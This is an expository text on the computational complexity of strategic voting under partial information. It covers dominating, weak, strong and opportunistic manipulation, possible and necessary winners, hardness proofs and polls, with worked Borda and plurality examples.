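If E contains a single profile, she has full information, and a dominating manipulation is a lie that gets her a better winner. If E contains every profile, she has no information. Learning more can remove a dominating manipulation as well as create one. If the voter in the example learns that the third ballot is d a b c, then a wins whatever she does, and b d c a no longer dominates the truth. The *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) say that a larger information set makes a dominating manipulation harder to find. This is a fair description of the general tendency, but it doesn't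 hold for every pair of sets.

For a given rule and kind of information, Conitzer and colleagues distinguish three possibilities:

- The rule is **immune** if no lie ever dominates the truth.
- It is **resistant** if deciding whether some lie dominates the truth is NP-hard.
- It is **vulnerable** if some lie sometimes dominates the truth and a polynomial-time algorithm can tell when.

The last two depend on how one writes down the information set. Computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input, so if the input listed all the possible profiles, an algorithm could check them one by one and still count as fast. The theory therefore needs a compact description, such as a partial order for each voter that contains only the comparisons the manipulator knows. An extension of a partial order is a full ranking that agrees with it. In the example, the third voter's partial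 order is "d above a", which has twelve extensions.

### A voter who knows nothing

Without any information, every lie is dangerous under many common rules. Conitzer and colleagues state three results, and Xia (2011), in *Computational Voting Theory*, a doctoral thesis, gives the proofs:

- Every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one is immune. This covers Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs and the cup.
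- Borda is immune.
- Every other scoring rule is immune if there are at least 6(*m* − 2) other voters, where *m* is the number of candidates. That means 12 others for four candidates and 48 for ten.

The results don't cover STV, which is neither a scoring rule nor certain to elect a Condorcet winner.

All three rely on the possibility that only two candidates are in contention and the lie reverses the voter's true order of them. Any lie must put some candidate y above a candidate x whom the voter really prefers. Suppose half of the other voters rank x first and y second, and the other half rank y first and x second. Both candidates then beat everyone else and tie with each other, so the truthful ballot makes x the Condorcet winner and the lie makes y the winner instead. Since the voter can't rule out this profile, the lie isn't safe.

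If the number of other voters is odd, one extra ballot puts x or y ahead by one vote. The voter's own ballot then either widens the lead to two or produces a tie. Xia chooses the extra ballot so that voting truthfully elects x and lying elects y. This works under rules such as Copeland and maximin that settle a tie between two such candidates by a fixed order.

The same danger appears in the Borda example if the voter doesn't know the first two ballots. Suppose the three other voters cast a d b c, d a c b and d a b c, so that a has 7 points and d has 8. Her truthful ballot raises a to 9, and a wins. The ballot b d c a instead raises d, her last choice, to 10, and d wins.

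Under other scoring rules, the rest of the electorate must be large enough to put any two candidates well ahead of all the others. Xia uses ballots that all have x and y in the top two places and rotate the other candidates evenly through the places below. A small group may be unable to do this. For example, consider veto with four candidates and one other voter, where the manipulator's true ranking is b c a d. The two voters can rank at most two candidates last, so d, which loses every tie, can't win. If she lies by ranking a last, b wins, unless the other voter ranks b last, in which case c wins. If she votes truthfully, a wins, unless the other voter ranks a last, in which case b wins. The lie is better in three of the four cases and equally good in the fourth, so it dominates the truth even though she knows nothing about the other vote.

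### Possible and necessary winners

When ballots are partial orders, two simpler questions that involve no manipulator are whether a candidate is a possible winner, who wins in at least one extension of the known comparisons, or a necessary winner, who wins in all of them. Konczak and Lang introduced these problems in 2005 for someone who has collected only part of the voters' preferences and wants to know whether the election is already decided.

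If the voter in the example votes truthfully, a and b are possible winners and neither is a necessary winner. If she casts the lie b d c a, the possible winners are again a and b. One ballot dominates the other even though their possible winners are the same, so she can't compare ballots by looking only at who might win. She has to compare the results profile by profile.

Under Borda, it is easy to check whether a candidate is a necessary winner. The method takes one rival at a time and completes each ballot to favour the rival over the candidate as much as possible. The ballots don't affect one another, so if the rival still can't outscore the candidate, no other completion will change that. In the example, under the truthful ballot, a has 8 points and b has 6 before the third voter is added. The third ballot favours b most if it ranks b first and a last, which gives b 9 points to a's 8,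 so a isn't a necessary winner.

To show that a candidate is a possible winner, one must find a single completion of the ballots in which the candidate beats every rival, and lowering one rival on a ballot raises another. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2011) proves that the possible winner problem is NP-complete for Borda, Copeland, maximin, Bucklin and ranked pairs. The necessary winner problem is in P for scoring rules, maximin and Bucklin. For Copeland and ranked pairs it is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly. The hardness results hold even if each ballot has only a constant number of candidate pairs whose order is unknown.

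### Partly known ballots

No reasonable rule with three or more candidates is immune to manipulation when the voter's information comes as partial orders, because a fully known ballot is a special case of a partial order and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. The remaining question is whether the voter can tell when a lie dominates the truth. The table compares the results of Conitzer and colleagues with the two extreme cases.

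| Rule | She knows every ballot | She knows nothing | She knows part of each ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | easy | immune with at least 6(*m* − 2) others | easy |
| Borda | easy | immune | NP-hard with at most 4 unknown pairs per ballot |
| Maximin | easy | immune | NP-hard with at most 4 unknown pairs per ballot |
| Copeland, cup | easy | immune | NP-hard with a constant number of unknown pairs per ballot |
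| Ranked pairs | NP-hard | immune | NP-hard |
| STV | NP-hard | not covered | NP-hard |

With 20 candidates, a ballot contains 190 comparisons, so a voter who does not know four of them still knows 98 per cent of the ballot. Conitzer and colleagues call the results encouraging and consider restricting information a promising way to prevent strategic voting.

### The proof for Borda

Like the STV proof, this proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets, here with the triples {1,2,3}, {3,4,5}, {4,5,6} and {2,5,6}. The proof turns these into a Borda election with nine candidates: the manipulator's favourite w, her second choice s, a dummy z, and an element candidate for each of the numbers 1 to 6. Her true ranking is w, s, z, then the elements. The lie being tested is w, z, s, then the elements, which moves one point from s to z. Ties are broken in favour of s, then w, then the elements, then z.

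There are 268 other voters, and she knows 264 of their ballots completely. Each of the other four ballots belongs to a triple. The ballot for {1,2,3} ranks 1, 2, 3 and z in that order, then everyone else except w. She knows only that w is in one of the first five places, so the ballot has four unknown pairs, w against each of 1, 2, 3 and z.

If w is first on all four of these ballots and she votes truthfully, w has 1,100 points, s has 1,092, each element has 1,091 and z has 946. Every place that w moves down costs it one point and gives a point to the candidate it passes. Now ask whether s can win:

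1. Candidate w must lose at least 8 points, because s wins a tie.
2. Each element can gain at most 1 point, or it overtakes s. The six elements can therefore take at most 6 of the 8 points.
3. The dummy z must take at least 2, so w must fall to fifth place on at least two of the four ballots.
4. On each such ballot, all three elements of the triple gain a point. Since no element may gain twice, these triples can't overlap, and six elements leave room for only two of them. Together they form an exact cover.

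| Ballots on which w is fifth | w | s | Elements | Winner if truthful | Winner after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} | 1,092 | 1,092 | all 1,092 | s | w |
| {1,2,3} and {3,4,5} | 1,092 | 1,092 | element 3 has 1,093 | element 3 | element 3 |
| none | 1,100 | 1,092 | all 1,091 | w | w |

In the first row, all candidates except z are tied and s wins the tie-break. The lie takes a point from s, so the voter's favourite, w, wins instead. In every other profile the lie doesn't change the outcome. The lie therefore dominates voting truthfully exactly when s is a possible winner, which happens exactly when the list of triples contains an exact cover.

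This shows that comparing two given ballots is NP-hard. To show that deciding whether any dominating ballot exists is also hard, Xia adds more partly known ballots. With these ballots, any lie that brings an element closer to w can backfire, so only harmless lies remain.

For rules that depend only on pairwise contests, Conitzer and colleagues give a shorter proof. They add a voter whose ballot is the exact reverse of the manipulator's true ranking, so that her truthful ballot has no effect on any contest. Her lie moves some candidates from just below s to just above it, which reduces s's margin against each of them by two votes and changes nothing else. If the other ballots are arranged so that this makes her favourite win whenever s would have won, and otherwise makes no difference, the lie dominates the truth exactly when s is a possible winner. Deciding whether the lie dominates is therefore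 hard whenever the possible winner problem is. This proof works for Copeland and the cup, and maximin has a separate proof from exact cover.

### Why easy rules become hard

Under full information, Greedy-Manipulation makes Borda easy to manipulate by checking each candidate's score as it fills in the ballot. In the election above, the manipulator has only two ballots to compare, and in any one profile she can quickly find the winner under each. But each of the four partly known ballots has five extensions, so her information set has 5^4 = 625 profiles. With 60 elements and 100 triples, it has about 8 × 10^69. A fast method for one profile doesn't give her a fast way to find the one profile among these in which her lie matters.

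As with the other hardness results, the problem is hard only if the number of candidates can grow. If that number is fixed and the rule ignores who cast which ballot, the voter can check in polynomial time every tally compatible with what she knows.

The result also has a weakness as a protection against manipulation. In the Borda election, the lie can never hurt the voter, because it either elects w instead of s or has no effect, whether or not there is an exact cover. A cautious voter can therefore lie without solving the NP-hard problem, which is only to find out whether the lie might help. The same is true in the proofs for Copeland, maximin and the cup.

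Checking that a lie is harmless can also be hard. Suppose the roles in the Borda election are swapped, so that the true ranking begins w z s and the lie begins w s z. The lie then changes the winner from w to s in exactly the profiles that correspond to an exact cover. But this lie never helps, so no voter would want to use it. A hardness result that matters to cautious voters would need elections in which a tempting lie could either help or harm.

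Domination combines both kinds of question, because the lie must be better in some profile and at least as good in every profile. If the voter also has to find the lie, the problem is to decide whether any ballot passes a test over all profiles. This places it in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that begins with P and NP. NP-hardness is only a lower bound on the problem's difficulty. In 2011, Conitzer and colleagues were working on completeness results for the higher levels, which would determine that difficulty exactly.

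A manipulator who knows only part of the votes may also ask whether they can get one chosen candidate elected. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) finds no apparent link between the complexity of that question and the complexity of dominating manipulation.

### A flow algorithm for plurality and veto

Plurality stays easy because only first places count, so a voter needs to consider only *m* − 1 lies, one for each candidate other than her favourite. For each lie, the algorithm checks whether it is better than the truth in at least one extension and worse in none. If so, the lie dominates the truth.

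Suppose five others vote on a, b and c. Two rank a first, two rank b first, and all the manipulator knows about the fifth is that they rank c above a. Her true ranking is c b a, and she considers voting for b. The algorithm checks whether this lie could turn a win for a into a win for b. One ballot can overturn only a narrow lead, so the algorithm goes through the few combinations of vote totals for a and b that would allow this. For example, a and b might each have exactly 2 votes from the others, with at most 1 for c. The algorithm then checks whether the five voters could produce these totals.

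It treats the question as a network of pipes:

- A source sends one unit, a first place, to each of the five voters.
- Each voter can pass the unit on to any candidate who could be first on their ballot, meaning that she knows of nobody who stands above that candidate. The fifth voter can pass it to b or c.
- Candidates a and b drain into the sink through pipes of capacity 2.
- The remaining candidates have a pipe whose capacity is the most votes they may have, and these pipes join in one that holds exactly the remaining 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 unit.

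All five units can reach the sink only if a and b receive exactly 2 each and no other candidate exceeds the limit. Standard algorithms quickly find the largest flow through such a network. Here all five units get through if the fifth voter's goes to c, so the lie can help. If the manipulator then votes for c, all three candidates tie and a wins, but if she votes for b, b wins by 3 votes to 2.

The algorithm then looks for profiles in which voting for c is better. Candidate c would need at least two votes from the others, because a already has 2 and wins ties. Only the fifth voter could vote for c, so no flow exists, and voting for b dominates the truthful vote. The algorithm only has to vary the two winners and their votes, so it checks polynomially many networks. The same method works for veto, using last places.

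The method relies on each voter having only one unit to place. Under Borda, a voter who moves w down four places changes the scores of five candidates at once, and this kind of network can't represent that.

### How many ballots must she know?

*It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) measures how much a voter needs to know before a lie can be safe. The voter knows some ballots completely and nothing about the others. The paper defines a rule's RAT-degree, where RAT stands for risk-avoiding truthfulness, as the smallest number of known ballots that can make a lie both safe and possibly useful. If no lie is ever useful, the degree is *n*, the total number of voters.

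| Rule | RAT-degree with *n* voters and *m* candidates | With 1,000 voters and 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Any scoring rule | from about *n*/*m* to about *n*/2 | from 99 to 501 |
| Plurality (*n* even) | *n*/2 + 1 | 501 |
| Veto | about *n*/*m* | 99 to 101 |

Under plurality, a voter usually lies by abandoning a favourite who can't win. This isn't safe if she knows at most half of the ballots, because the unknown voters might support her favourite so strongly that her truthful vote would create a tie with a rival, while abandoning the favourite would let the rival win outright. Under veto, a lie becomes safe when she knows that her least favourite candidate can't win, because she can then use her last place against someone else. With *m* candidates, knowing that about one ballot in *m* puts that candidate last is enough, because the remaining last places can't push every other candidate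 below it.

The RAT-degree describes the best case for the manipulator. Under plurality with 501 known ballots, some combinations of those ballots allow a safe lie, but most might not. The RAT-degree also doesn't measure how long it takes to find the lie.

A voting rule that can rarely be manipulated may still let a voter lie safely when she knows only one other ballot. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026) considers an election in which each voter names one candidate. A candidate named by every voter wins, and otherwise a fixed status quo wins. With more voters than candidates, this rule has the fewest manipulable profiles among rules that use such ballots, treat voters alike and let every candidate win. But if a voter prefers p to q and q to the status quo, and knows that one other ballot names q, then p cannot win unanimously, so naming q can only help her. The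 rule's RAT-degree is therefore 1, however large the electorate is.

Yoshimura also proves an upper limit. Suppose a rule of this kind treats all voters alike, elects any candidate whom everyone names, and never makes a winner lose because another voter switches to it. Then, in some situation, a voter who knows half the electorate's ballots, rounded up, can lie safely. If the number of voters is odd, the rule that elects the middle voter's favourite on a line reaches this limit, even if preferences don't follow the line.

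Some rules have a much higher degree, but they are strange. Hartman and colleagues describe one that applies a scrambling function to all the ballots to pick one voter, then elects that voter's favourite. Any lie might lose a voter the chance of being picked, so she has to know all the other ballots before a lie is safe. But under this rule a voter may also do better by not voting. It is an open question whether a natural rule without that flaw can have a degree well above *n*/2.

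### What caution rules out

A cautious voter, as defined here, lies only if the lie can't make things worse. *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (2019) calls this a natural assumption about voters, and it requires neither probabilities nor knowing how much she likes each candidate. It also rules out a lie that does worse in even one case, however many cases it improves. In the Borda example, the ballot b c d a elects b in seven of the twelve cases, c in two and a in three, while the truth elects b in only two. If the cases are equally likely and she likes candidate a only slightly more than c, she should prefer this lie to the truth, but it isn't a dominating manipulation.

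Immunity therefore means that every lie fails in some conceivable profile, however unlikely. The proof for Condorcet-consistent rules uses a profile in which every other voter ranks the same two candidates at the top, though hardly anyone may actually support those two. A voter who has seen a single opinion poll can rule out that profile, and the theorem then no longer applies to her.

Under an immune rule, the truth isn't necessarily the best ballot either. No other ballot dominates it, but the same holds for many lies. Another definition calls a lie an "obvious manipulation" if its best possible result beats the truth's best, or its worst possible result beats the truth's worst. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) describes immunity without information as a weaker requirement than ruling out obvious manipulations, while Hartman and colleagues treat the two requirements as independent.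 The definitions support Hartman and colleagues. A lie that improves only some middling results, leaving the best and worst unchanged, dominates the truth without being obvious. A lie with a better worst case is obvious, but it may do worse than the truth in other profiles and so not dominate it.

The information set also has to contain the ballots the others will cast. If she knows their true preferences rather than their ballots, she must assume that they vote truthfully, as *How does uncertainty about other voters determine a strategic vote?* (2018) points out. If they may be lying too, her information set is larger than their preferences suggest, and a lie that looked safe may not be. A dominant strategy in game theory does not rely on this assumption, because it has to be best whatever the others do.

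The most familiar kind of strategic voting, deserting a small party for the less bad of two large ones, fails the cautious test. Under plurality with 1,000 voters, a small party's supporter would have to know at least 501 other ballots before she could safely switch. A poll doesn't give her that certainty, so switching because of one carries a risk that this definition does not allow.

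## How hard is it to elect a chosen candidate when votes are partly unknown?

A dominating manipulation must do at least as well as the truthful ballot in every profile the manipulator considers possible. A voter who mainly wants one candidate to win may ask a simpler question, and Palash Dey, Neeldhara Misra and Y. Narahari define three such questions in *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting*. The manipulator has a target candidate and knows a partial order for each of the other voters. An extension gives every other voter a full ranking consistent with that voter's partial order.

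- Weak manipulation: can some ballot elect the target in at least one extension?
- Strong manipulation: can a single ballot elect the target in every extension?
- Opportunistic manipulation: can a single ballot elect the target in every extension where she could elect it at all? Dey and colleagues call these extensions viable.

In the four-candidate Borda election, two voters cast a b c d and a c b d, and the manipulator, who wants b to win, knows only that the third voter ranks d above a. She can elect b exactly when the third voter ranks b above a. This happens in eight of the twelve extensions, and the ballot b d c a succeeds in all eight, so weak and opportunistic manipulation are possible. Strong manipulation is impossible because no ballot of hers elects b in the other four extensions. If she knew instead that the third voter ranks b above a, the same ballot would elect b in every extension.

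Opportunistic manipulation can fail even when the manipulator is missing only one comparison. Suppose three voters cast a b c d, b c d a and d a c b. She knows that the fourth ranks a third and b last, but not whether c or d comes first. She wants b to win.

| Fourth ballot | Result of b d a c | Result of b c a d |
|---|---|---|
| c d a b | b wins a tie with d at 8 points | c wins by 9 points to 8 |
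| d c a b | d wins by 9 points to 8 | b wins a tie with c at 8 points |

If the manipulator ranks a second, a ties with b and wins the tie-break. She must instead give second place to whichever of c and d the fourth voter ranked lower. That candidate differs between the two extensions, so she can elect b in either one, but no single ballot elects b in both.

### The results for one manipulator

The table gives Dey and colleagues' results for a single manipulator. Each number in brackets is the maximum number of comparisons missing from any one ballot in the elections used in the proof.

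| Rule | Weak | Opportunistic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | easy | easy | easy |
| *k*-approval | NP-complete for *k* ≥ 2 (4) | coNP-hard for *k* ≥ 3 (15) | easy |
| *k*-veto | NP-complete for *k* ≥ 2 | coNP-hard for *k* ≥ 4 (15) | easy |
| Bucklin | NP-complete (16) | coNP-hard (15) | easy |
| Fallback | NP-complete (16) | easy | easy |
| Borda | NP-complete | coNP-hard (7) | easy |
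| Maximin | NP-complete | coNP-hard (8) | easy |
| Copeland | NP-complete, unless a tie counts half a point | coNP-hard (8) | coNP-hard (10) |

Under *k*-veto, each voter takes a point from each of her bottom *k* candidates. The hardness results for *k*-approval and *k*-veto hold for any fixed *k* in the stated range.

A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers one can check quickly. One such problem is "Does this ballot elect b in every extension?", because a single extension in which b loses proves that the answer is "no". Like an NP-hard problem, a coNP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

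All the rules in the table are easy to manipulate for a single voter who knows every ballot. Rules that are hard even then, such as STV and ranked pairs, stay hard for weak and strong manipulation when votes are partly unknown. Dey and colleagues say the same of opportunistic manipulation, but this doesn't follow from their definition. When ballots are complete there is only one extension, and the answer is always yes, because either the manipulator has a ballot that elects the target in that extension, or the extension isn't viable and the condition holds trivially.

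### Weak manipulation and a helpful stranger

Weak manipulation is a possible winner problem in which the manipulator's own ballot is also unknown. Weak manipulation is therefore easy wherever the possible winner problem is easy, as under plurality and veto. The converse needs its own proof, because the manipulator's ballot may let a candidate win who had no chance without it.

Under 2-approval, for example, she can give the target one extra point. To cancel this advantage, the proof adds one ballot for each rival, giving one point to that rival and one to a dummy candidate with no other support. The target and its original rivals each have one more point than before, so she can elect the target in some extension exactly when it was already a possible winner.

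Dey, Misra and Narahari's *Manipulation is Harder with Incomplete Votes* (2015) left open the case of a single manipulator under Borda. They knew that the problem is NP-complete for a coalition of two, but wrote that this did not help. Their later paper uses that result to show that the problem is also NP-hard for a single manipulator. It replaces one member of the coalition with a voter about whom the remaining manipulator knows only that they rank the target first, while she knows every other ballot completely. She can elect the target in some extension, meaning some way of completing the unknown ballot, exactly when two coordinated manipulators could, because in one extension the unknown voter votes as the second manipulator would have.

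The same argument works for maximin and for most versions of Copeland. It doesn't cover the version that gives half a point for a tie, because it relies on a hardness result for coalitions that excludes that version. The half-point version elects the same candidates as the version in the first section.

The proof also shows how little weak manipulation requires. With 20 candidates, the stranger has about 1.2 × 10^17 possible ballots, and only one of them has to let the chosen candidate win.

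### Why strong manipulation is mostly easy

Strong manipulation resembles the necessary winner problem, because the manipulator can check each rival separately, in the extension that most favors it. In weak manipulation, as in the possible winner problem, all the rivals must stay behind the target in the same extension.

Under Borda, for each rival, the algorithm completes the other ballots to make that rival's lead over the target as large as possible. Each ballot contributes to the lead independently, so the algorithm can complete them separately. It then puts the target first on the manipulator's ballot and works out which places are safe for each rival. The table shows the calculation for the four-candidate election when the manipulator knows that the third voter ranks b above a.

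| Rival | Largest possible lead over b before she votes | Safe places on her ballot |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 points | last |
| c | 2 points | third or last |
| d | −1 point | any |

Ranking b first gives it 3 points. Candidate a wins ties against b, so it can't gain any points from her ballot, while c and d lose ties against b and may draw level with it. Only the ballot b d c a puts every rival in a safe place. If she knows only that the third voter ranks d above a, then a may lead b by 5 points, and no place on her ballot is safe for a. In general, the algorithm must match each rival to a safe place, which it can do quickly, as in the search for the smallest lie.

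A similar algorithm works for maximin. For every rival and every opponent that might determine the target's score, it finds the extension that is worst for the target. It then fills in the manipulator's ballot from the top, as Greedy-Manipulation does, placing a rival next only if the target stays ahead of that rival in all these extensions.

Copeland is the exception because the worst case for the target can't be put together ballot by ballot. Under Borda, every point a rival gains on a ballot brings its score closer to the target's. Under Copeland, how one ballot ranks two candidates matters only if enough other ballots agree to change the result of their contest, and rearranging one ballot affects several contests at once. Xia and Conitzer had already proved that even recognising a necessary winner is coNP-complete under this rule.

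The proof for strong manipulation again uses exact cover by 3-sets. The triples {1,2,3}, {3,4,5}, {4,5,6} and {2,5,6} become an election with ten candidates: the target t, one candidate for each element, and three others, d, w and z. Each triple has one partly known ballot, and the known ballots decide most of the contests.

- Candidate t is certain to beat d and all six elements and to lose to z. Only its contest with w is open.
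- Candidate z is certain to beat t and to lose to d and w. Its contests with the six elements are open.

So z can catch up with t only if z beats all six elements and w beats t. To beat an element, z must be ranked above it on the ballot of a triple that contains it, and on any such ballot t is ranked above w. But w beats t only if t is ranked above w on at most two of the four ballots. So two triples must contain all six elements, and therefore form an exact cover.

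The manipulator's best ballot in this election obviously ranks t first and z last. The only hard part is telling whether it is certain to work.

### Opportunistic manipulation

The hardness proofs for opportunistic manipulation build elections in which the manipulator needs different ballots for different extensions, as in the example with c and d. For 3-approval, the proof turns the four triples into an election with twelve candidates: the target t, the six elements, a candidate d who cannot win, and x, y, z1 and z2.

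Each triple again has one partly known ballot. The manipulator knows that its top seven places go to the triple's three elements, in a known order, and to y, x, z1 and z2, of which y ranks highest. She doesn't know how the two groups mix or how x, z1 and z2 are ordered, so 15 pairwise comparisons are missing. The important unknown is which candidates take the top three places.

Suppose first that the elements take the top three places on all four ballots and that the manipulator votes for t. The known ballots are chosen so that each element is then level with t, while y, z1 and z2 are three points behind and x is two behind. For t to win alone, three things must hold:

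1. Each element loses at least one point.
2. Candidates y, z1 and z2 gain at most two points each.
3. Candidate x gains at most one point.

An element can drop out of a ballot's top three only if y enters the top three, and y can do this on at most two ballots. So on two ballots, y and two of x, z1 and z2 must replace all three elements, and the two triples can't overlap. Some extension is therefore viable exactly when there is an exact cover.

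If there is an exact cover, the two ballots give four points in total to x, z1 and z2, which together have room for five, so only one of the three can take another point. The manipulator must give one point to t, one to d, and the last to whichever of x, z1 and z2 still has room. That can be any of the three, depending on the extension, so no ballot works in every viable extension and the answer is no. If there is no exact cover, no extension is viable, so every ballot passes the test and the answer is yes.

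This weakens the result as a barrier to manipulation. In the elections where the answer is yes, the target can't win, so the ballots that pass the test achieve nothing. In the other elections, no ballot passes. All of the paper's hardness proofs for opportunistic manipulation have this structure. If the definition also required at least one viable extension, the answer would be no in every election the proofs construct, so the proofs don't show that a useful opportunistic ballot is hard to recognise.

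Opportunistic manipulation is easy when one ballot is best in every extension. Under fallback voting, where voters rank only the candidates they approve of, the manipulator can approve only the target. This gives the target all the support she can give and its rivals none, so if any ballot elects the target, this one does. Under plurality, the same holds for a vote for the target, so for both rules the answer to the opportunistic question is always yes. Weak manipulation stays hard under fallback because, even though she knows which ballot to cast, she must still determine whether any extension of the other votes makes it succeed. Bucklin elections are fallback elections in which everyone ranks all the candidates, so the hardness proof for Bucklin carries over.

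Under veto, she still has to choose which rival to put last. For each pair of rivals, a flow algorithm checks whether the target wins in some extension if she puts one of them last but not if she puts the other last.

### How much has to be missing?

The numbers in the results table come from particular proofs, and fewer missing comparisons may be enough. Dey and Misra (2016), in *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information that makes Finding Possible Winners Hard*, found the exact thresholds for the possible winner problem. It becomes NP-complete at the following number of missing comparisons per ballot, and with one fewer it is in P:

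- four for *k*-approval and *k*-veto, with *k* at least 2
- two for Borda, maximin and Bucklin
- two for Copeland if a tie counts as nothing or as a full win.

If a tie under Copeland counts as anything in between, such as half a point, a single missing comparison per ballot is enough.

For *k*-approval with a fixed *k*, weak manipulation also becomes hard at four missing comparisons per ballot. With at most three, the manipulator can try every set of *k* − 1 other candidates to approve alongside her chosen one, and solve an easy possible winner problem for each. She can't do this under Borda because there are too many different ballots to try.

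It also matters which comparisons are missing. The manipulator might know how a voter ranks tiers of candidates but nothing about the order within each tier. For example, she may know only each voter's favourite. Van Oostveen (2018), in *What You Know About People's Preferences Matters*, showed that finding a dominating manipulation under *k*-approval is easy if every ballot has this form. Weak manipulation is then easy too, because each ballot gives points to some whole tiers and any remaining points can go to any members of the next, which makes it a flow problem like the one for plurality.

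The ballots in the 3-approval proof don't have this form, since the manipulator knows that y is above x but not how either compares with the elements. Van Oostveen found such ballots in the hardness proofs she examined for possible winners and dominating manipulation, and asked whether hardness always depends on them. It doesn't for possible winners under Borda, because the election with the helpful stranger contains only complete ballots, one ballot with the target in the top tier and everyone else in the second, and the manipulator's own ballot, which is a single tier.

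### Which aim describes a real voter?

Dey and colleagues suggest that weak manipulation suits an optimist and strong manipulation a pessimist, and they call for experiments on how people manipulate with incomplete information. Neither kind of manipulation gives a voter much guidance. In the four-candidate example, the truthful ballot, b a c d, already elects b in two of the twelve extensions, so it passes the weak test just as b d c a does. The strong test is easy to carry out, but a single voter's ballot will seldom pass it in a large election. Her ballot can make up only a few points, so the target must not trail any rival by more than that in any extension, and such a target is almost certain to win without her.

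Opportunistic manipulation gives the voter more help in choosing a ballot. It selects b d c a over b c d a, which elects b in only seven of the eight viable extensions. But it ignores the extensions where her target cannot win. In the earlier case where she also didn't know the first two ballots, b d c a could elect d, her last choice, in such an extension. A voter who also cares about who wins if her target loses needs to compare ballots in those extensions too.

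All three problems also fix the target candidate in advance, but a real voter may first have to decide which candidate to support. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) models plurality voting without a fixed target and instead gives the voter a numerical value for each possible winner. She compares a new vote with her current one by the best and worst average gains that her information allows. In one version, a number between 0 and 1 sets how much weight she gives to the worst average gain, so she can fall anywhere between the optimist and the pessimist.

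## What can a voter do with a poll or with probabilities?

Voters may have seen a poll, which summarises all the ballots, or have a rough idea of how likely each result is, but they rarely know part of every other voter's ballot.

### Knowing only who is ahead

Suppose a manipulator votes with nine other people under plurality, and ties go to the alphabetically earlier candidate. Her true ranking, from best to worst, is c, b, a. She has heard only that a leads among the other nine, and wonders whether to vote for b instead of c.

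| First places of a, b, c among the others | Winner if she votes for c | Winner if she votes for b |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 1 | a | b |
| 4, 1, 4 | c | a |

Candidate a leads in both rows, so the voter can't tell them apart. Voting for b helps her in the first row and hurts her in the second, so it isn't a dominating manipulation. If she also learns that the scores are 4, 4 and 1, she knows that c can't win, so voting for b is safe and useful. Conitzer and colleagues observed in 2011 that knowing the current winner gives a cautious voter no reason to lie under most rules, while knowing the scores often does.

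The answer changes if the poll includes the manipulator's own ballot. In *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information* (Reijngoud and Endriss, 2012), the manipulator answers the poll truthfully along with everyone else, and the others then vote as they said they would. If a wins a poll of all ten voters, she knows that a will win the election if she votes for c. This rules out the second row. Candidate a is her last choice, so voting for b can't give her a worse result and might elect b.

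A voter whose third choice wins the poll can swap her first two choices. Only her second choice gains points, so either the winner stays the same or her second choice wins. Reijngoud and Endriss prove that this works for every scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second, with at least three candidates and four voters. *Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information* (Endriss, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2016) uses similar swaps for Copeland, maximin and *k*-approval.

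Veto is different because the voter's truthful ballot already vetoes her least favourite candidate. If she vetoes someone else, her least favourite gains a point and may overtake the winner. With *m* candidates and at least 2*m* − 2 voters, she can never rule this out if she knows only the winner. If she knows the scores, she may be able to rule it out and then lie safely.

### Knowing who wins each pairwise contest

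A poll can also report which candidate wins each pairwise contest, without the margins. Suppose four voters take part, all three contests between a, b and c end in ties, and the manipulator's true ranking is b a c. Under maximin, each candidate has a score of 2 and a wins the tie-break. If she casts b c a instead, c beats a by 3 votes to 1, which lowers a's score to 1. Candidates b and c still have 2 points each, and b wins the tie-break. This works whichever ballots produced the ties.

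The table shows, for each kind of poll, whether some voter could ever cast an untruthful ballot that can't hurt her and may help her. The poll includes her truthful ballot.

| Rule | Poll reports the winner | Poll reports all scores | Poll reports who wins each pairwise contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | yes | yes | no, with at least 10 voters |
| *k*-approval, *k* from 2 to *m* − 2 | yes | yes | no, with enough voters |
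| Veto | no, with at least 2*m* − 2 voters | yes | not covered |
| Borda | yes | yes | yes |
| Copeland | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximin | yes | yes | yes, but not if every candidate loses a contest |

Under plurality with ten or more voters, pairwise results are of no use to a voter because she can't tell from them who has the most first places. Reijngoud and Endriss argue that if a poll lets a voter work out the winner for every ballot she might cast, she is as well informed as the voter in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, so the theorem applies. A poll that reports scores meets this condition for every scoring rule.

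A more detailed poll may remove one voter's reason to lie, but it can't make a rule immune if the rule can be manipulated with a less detailed poll. If a lie helps a voter in some election and the less detailed poll shows her that it is safe, the more detailed poll only rules out some of the profiles she considered possible. The lie is still safe in the remaining profiles, which include the actual one, where it helps her.

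Reijngoud and Endriss also strengthened one earlier result about voters who know nothing and corrected another. With *m* candidates, scoring rules are immune once there are 2*m* − 2 voters. For ten candidates that is 18 voters, where the earlier theorem required 48. The earlier claim that every rule that elects Condorcet winners is immune fails when the number of voters is even, although Copeland and maximin are still immune. Their counterexample is a rule that elects voter 1's last choice whenever there is no Condorcet winner. With three candidates and four voters, voter 1 can safely put her second choice last under this rule.

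These results all concern whether a safe lie exists. Most of the lies in the proofs just swap the voter's first two choices, which takes almost no computation, so a rule's computational difficulty offers little protection against a cautious voter with a poll. Her main problem is that the others may not vote as the poll suggests.

### When the others respond to the poll too

Other voters may also change their votes because of the poll. Reijngoud and Endriss simulated elections with repeated polls, in which voters took turns changing their ballots. Each voter moved her favourite among the two or three leading candidates to the top. In 10,000 random elections that had a Condorcet winner, each with 50 voters and five candidates, the polls significantly increased how often plurality, STV and Bucklin elected that candidate, but made no significant difference under Borda.

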